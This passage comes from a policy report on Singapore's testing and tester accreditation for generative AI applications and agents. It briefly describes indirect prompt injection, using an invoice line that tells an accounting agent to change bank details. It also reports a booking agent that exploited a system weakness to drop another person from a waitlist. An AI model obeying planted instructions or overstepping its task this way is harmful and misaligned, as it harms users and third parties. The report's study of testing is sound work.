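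The pilot also did not look for dangerous capabilities in the underlying models, such as the ability to help make a weapon, and none of the eight kinds of risk in the Foundation's chart covers them. The Foundation said that work on model safety is "necessary, but not sufficient" for reliable applications. This is a sensible division of labour, because a hospital that rents a model can't examine it as closely as the company that trained it. But it leaves the hospital dependent on that company's safety work, and a perfectly accurate medical summariser might still run on a model that other people could use to do harm.

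### Agents and the 2026 cases

Only three of the 17 applications used an LLM to direct the steps of an AI agent. One was CheckMate, a service that checks suspected scams and online claims. Its tester, Advai, learned what each step passed to the next and used that information to design better attacks.

The Foundation, by then led by Lee Wan Sie, presented 13 more cases in May 2026, bringing the total to 30 applications, according to its *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The Foundation explicitly described two of the new applications as using agents: a hiring assistant from impress.ai, tested by Asenion, and an accounting application from Earlybird AI, tested by Knovel Engineering. Most of the others were chatbots or similar assistants, including one that gives junior doctors at Changi General Hospital guidance on treatment and doses.

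Galvez (2026), in *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*, interpreted these projects as a move from testing models to watching how autonomous systems behave in use. The Foundation had called for much the same shift a year earlier, and its overview of the new cases reports no finding that overturns the pilot's advice. An earlier follow-up, in which Dynamo AI tested Fourtitude's chatbot, supports that advice. AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* (2025) reported the lesson that a company can't simply copy safety filters from one setting to another.

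Agents make it more important to inspect the steps inside an application. If an accounting agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it will complete only about 82 percent of its jobs without an error, assuming the errors are independent. A tester who sees only the finished accounts would also miss anything the agent did wrong that doesn't show up in them, such as opening payroll files it had no reason to read.

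In a separate trial of agents by Google and Singapore government agencies, early safety tests stopped because the model's default filters blocked the harmful prompts that testers needed to send, Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI agents sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* reported. The agencies also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling an accounting agent to change the supplier's bank details. To test for this, testers plant hostile material where the agent will read it and check what the agent does.

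Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls for realistic test environments and "meaningful thresholds". The pilot's four choices don't include setting a threshold. A hospital that learns its chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time still has to decide whether that is good enough, and the answer may be different for questions about parking than for questions about drug doses.

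## Can independent AI testing become a trusted industry?

On 29 May 2025, the day the Foundation published the pilot's findings, Kundu said that demand was growing for a way to identify safe and reliable generative AI applications. *Demand for AI testing accreditation growing, Singapore's AI Verify says* (Yoo and Damazo-Santos, 2025) reports that testers wanted to prove their credibility and buyers wanted someone to vouch for the products. Singapore now has a testing guide, a scheme that matches deployers with testers, and an accreditation programme. These make it easier to find a competent tester, but do less to ensure that the tester is independent or that careless companies hire one.

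Competence matters because a hospital that wants its chatbot tested often can't tell a good tester from a bad one. Suppose a thorough test is worth $60,000 to the hospital and costs the tester $40,000, while a superficial test is worth $10,000 and costs $5,000. The two reports look similar. If the hospital thinks half of all testers are thorough, it should pay no more than the average value, $35,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a thorough test, so careful firms leave the market or test less thoroughly. The hospital ends up with a superficial test, although it would have paid $50,000 for a test it knew was thorough. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.

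The AI Verify Foundation said in May 2026 that businesses struggled to identify capable AI testing firms because there was no clear definition of a qualified one, EDB (2026) reported. Nurdianah Md Nur's *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* quotes Josephine Teo, now Minister for Digital Development and Information, as saying that deployers "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?" The Foundation and Teo both want more testing, and their statements are not sales data, but the pilot's participants had described the same difficulty. In the Foundation's *What's next?*, they asked for accreditation of testing firms and for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system.

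### A common way to test

IMDA's Starter Kit was the first response. The draft covered the same four risks as Moonshot's general release, and more than 60 companies commented on it during a four-week consultation that ended on 25 June 2025. IMDA published the final version in January 2026, after Kundu had left, and added bias in decision-making to the risks covered.

IMDA recommends two tests for bias. Parity testing compares results across groups, such as the shares of men and women that a hiring application shortlists. Perturbation testing changes one detail, such as the name on a CV, and checks whether the recommendation changes. An application that marks people down for career breaks could pass a perturbation test that changes only the name, because the career break stays on the CV. Parity testing might reveal a gap between men and women, but the tester would still need to find out whether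 a legitimate difference in qualifications explained it.

The final version also covers pass marks, which the pilot's approach to test design left out. IMDA advises organisations to set their pass marks before they test, but it rejects a universal baseline because a diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. If the hospital demanded an error rate below 0.1 percent on drug doses, it would need about 3,000 tests without an error to show this with 95 percent confidence. Since each organisation chooses its own pass mark, two chatbots that both pass may differ greatly in quality.

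Testers start with the application's outputs and then examine its components, particularly if the outputs fall short. That order saves work, but a tester who examined the components only after seeing bad outputs could miss the fault SoftServe found at Changi General Hospital, where the software sometimes misread a fact but still gave the right recommendation.

IMDA published a separate kit for testing AI agents on 14 October 2026. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that it covers the tools an agent uses, the information it opens and whether it respects its permissions. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. The agent exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place would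 have missed this.

### Bringing deployers and testers together

A company needs to find a tester before a guide is much use to it. The Foundation had promised that, after the pilot, it would keep matching companies with testers in another form, perhaps an "assurance clinic". This service became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the Foundation and IMDA launched on 7 July 2025, while Kundu was still in charge.

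According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), a deployer can join the Sandbox with an application that uses an LLM or a similar model, is live or meant to go live, and would teach the organisers something new. Testing firms join to try out their methods and meet potential customers. Each pair of deployer and tester has up to three months, and the work ends in a published case study or report. Despite its name, the Sandbox provides no software environment for testing, and taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval.

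The AI Verify Foundation reported that by May 2026 the pilot and the Sandbox had together supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies. The Sandbox accounted for 13 of them, in about ten months. That is a useful number for learning how to test, but very small for an industry. Because participants must teach the organisers something new, the owner of an ordinary customer service chatbot may not qualify and would then have to find a tester on the open market.

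### Accrediting the testers

The AI Tester Accreditation Programme is meant to help such buyers. Teo announced it on 18 May 2026, eight months after Kundu left, and the Foundation launched it on 14 October with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had already been listed as testers in the pilot or the Sandbox. Advai, Asenion and Ernst & Young had also shown early interest but were not in the first group, possibly because they had not yet applied.

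AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out what a firm must show:

| Area | What the Foundation assesses |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | Whether the firm can perform the specific tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as the Starter Kit |
| Good standing | Its track record and its commitment to doing business in Singapore |
| Finances | Whether it can stay in business |
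| Operations | Whether it has the capacity to do the work |
| Business scope | Whether its abilities match the services it advertises |

The programme is for firms that sell testing of generative AI applications as a service. The pilot's participants had wanted accreditation for software used for testing too, but a company that sells only software can't apply. Firms pay no application or accreditation fee. They must renew their accreditation after 12 months, which lets the Foundation raise its standards as testing methods improve.

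The Foundation recognises a firm's competence within a documented scope and doesn't certify the systems the firm tests. Some headlines described the scheme as certifying testers, which could easily mislead buyers. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported that Ng stressed an accredited firm can't necessarily test every type of AI system. The Foundation also warns that an assessment may not cover newly emerging risks, differences in how a customer deploys the system, or connections to other companies' software. If an accredited firm tested the hospital chatbot in May and the hospital connected it to the appointment system in June, the hospital would be responsible for the new risk.

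The Foundation assesses what a firm is able to do, but a capable firm can still do a hurried job for a client with a small budget. Accreditation therefore may not make it safe for the hospital in the earlier example to pay for a thorough test. A stronger check would be to give every firm seeking accreditation the same AI application with, say, 20 planted faults and count how many each one found. This would also show how close the industry is to the participants' goal of two testers reaching the same result. The published criteria don't mention such a trial.

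### Guidance before binding rules

Singapore has mostly built these schemes before deciding whether to make testing compulsory. Both the Starter Kits and accreditation are voluntary. The Foundation described the programme as part of a "practical, risk-based approach" that aims to maximise innovation and adoption with appropriate guardrails, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Teo gave a reason to wait in September 2026, writing that safeguards for advanced AI "are still taking shape" and needed more research and testing, according to Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026). A law requiring today's tests could force companies to keep running them after better ones existed.

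The voluntary approach also applies to agents. IMDA launched a governance framework for them in January 2026 and added case studies from companies in May. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes the framework as guidance on deploying agents responsibly, with an emphasis on humans being ultimately accountable. Finance is a partial exception, because MAS expects banks to follow its AI guidelines even though they are not legislation.

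Kundu's statements are compatible with this policy, but he didn't fully defend it. His 2021 proposal to build AI checks into a bank's existing controls was about how a bank should organise itself, and his 2022 statement that regulators would adapt existing rules was a prediction. In his remark to MLex, he discussed demand for a filter but didn't say whether governments should require one.

### Working with other countries

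Testing firms have more to offer if foreign customers and regulators accept their results. In May 2025, during Kundu's tenure, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) matched the AI Verify framework's generative AI checks to NIST's own guidance, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The two agencies had done the same for traditional AI in 2023. Companies working in both countries can use these mappings, called "crosswalks", to see which evidence serves both frameworks. This saves paperwork, but it doesn't require an American customer to accept a Singaporean test.

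An international standard could go further. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI, at a meeting where more than 35 national bodies were expected. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the proposal draws on the Starter Kit and the Sandbox and aims to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The pilot's participants had asked for something similar, though the other countries still have to agree on the text.

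Governments have also tested models together. Singapore and Japan released a report in February 2025 on whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. Testers from an international network of AI safety institutes covered five kinds of harm, from violent crime to privacy, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* (2025). This testing of models was separate from the Foundation's work on applications.

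Kundu's work for the Global Partnership on AI was about how people collect, share and use data for AI, so it is better evidence of intergovernmental experience than of a position on accrediting testers.

Singapore hopes that companies could test once and comply globally. At a panel in Delhi in February 2026, Vukosi Marivate, a researcher who works on African languages, argued that this approach could overlook local languages and some governments' limited capacity to monitor AI, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026). IMDA is developing benchmarks for Southeast Asia, which partly addresses the concern about language, but they won't enable a government with few specialists to judge a test report.

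### Britain's different starting point

Britain has a larger assurance industry and is still working out how to recognise competence in it. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), counted more than 524 companies, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested that their contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. But specialist third-party firms were only a small part of the market, so these figures are a poor measure of independent testing.

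In June 2026, a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. These are meant to lead to professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Singapore moved sooner and accredited firms instead of people. An accreditor can check a firm's finances and capacity, but the specialists who earned the accreditation may leave, and they can't take it with them as they could a personal certificate.

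The consortium will also map what information testers need from their clients. This work could help Singapore, since access and confidentiality both caused problems in the pilot.

### Who pays the tester, and who accredits it

A tester's client is usually the company whose product it tests. A tester that reports too many faults may not get the next contract, and a client that mainly wants a reassuring report can look for a lenient tester. Accreditation gives testers a reputation to protect and requires them to document their evidence. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion said at a Foundation event that accreditation would let testers prove their independence as well as their competence. But the five published areas of assessment don't include independence, and the criteria contain no explicit rule on conflicts of interest. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society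 groups, still lists how to demonstrate independence as an open question in its project *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*. Requiring testers to disclose what else they sell to a client would be a modest start.

The Foundation, as accreditor, also has conflicts of interest. It promotes AI testing, writes or helps to write the guidance, decides which firms qualify and introduces them to customers. Resaro, one of the first five accredited firms, is also among the premier members that help set the direction of the Foundation's tools. None of this shows that the Foundation favoured anyone. The absence of fees removes one motive to approve weak applicants, and outsiders can compare the Starter Kit with a firm's methods. But the Foundation wants the industry to grow, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and only a separate body could credibly check whether it has been.

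Britain divides these jobs more clearly in a related field. UKAS, the national accreditation body, has accredited the standards company BSI to certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, while the technology department promotes the industry. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate doesn't show how often a particular chatbot is wrong.

### Tests that go out of date

A test result describes an application on the day of the test. The hospital may add leaflets the following week, or its supplier may replace the underlying model. The Foundation says that assessments don't cover later changes, and both Starter Kits recommend continued monitoring and retesting. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued at the Delhi panel that testing after deployment was even more important for agents.

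The weak point of accreditation is that it binds only the tester. A firm must renew its accreditation every year, but the hospital can keep citing an old test for as long as it likes. If the report included the exact version tested and the changes that should trigger a new test, it would be easier to notice when the hospital was citing an outdated test.

### Companies that never ask for a test

Voluntary testing attracts companies that already care about the results. A company that suspects its product is unsafe can avoid testing, or commission a test and not disclose it. Customers, investors and insurers could put some pressure on such companies. techUK, which represents British technology companies, reports that investors already ask for evidence of assurance and that insurers take it into account. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief whose non-profit AVERI wants independent audits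 of the most advanced models, also thinks insurers or investors could push AI companies to hire auditors, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). This pressure would work less well on a small developer that needs neither insurance nor outside money.

Singapore's government appears to accept that voluntary measures may not be enough. Teo wrote in September 2026 that AI would eventually need arrangements like those of civil aviation, which relies on thousands of standards and regulations that airlines must follow. The following month, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering tougher measures for high-risk uses. In November, Jasmin Lau, a minister of state, told Parliament that safeguards and standards for agents were still being developed, according to AsiaOne's *Who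 answers for AI agents?* (2026). If Singapore does make independent testing compulsory for hospitals or other high-risk users, five accredited firms probably wouldn't be enough, which is a practical reason to build the industry first.
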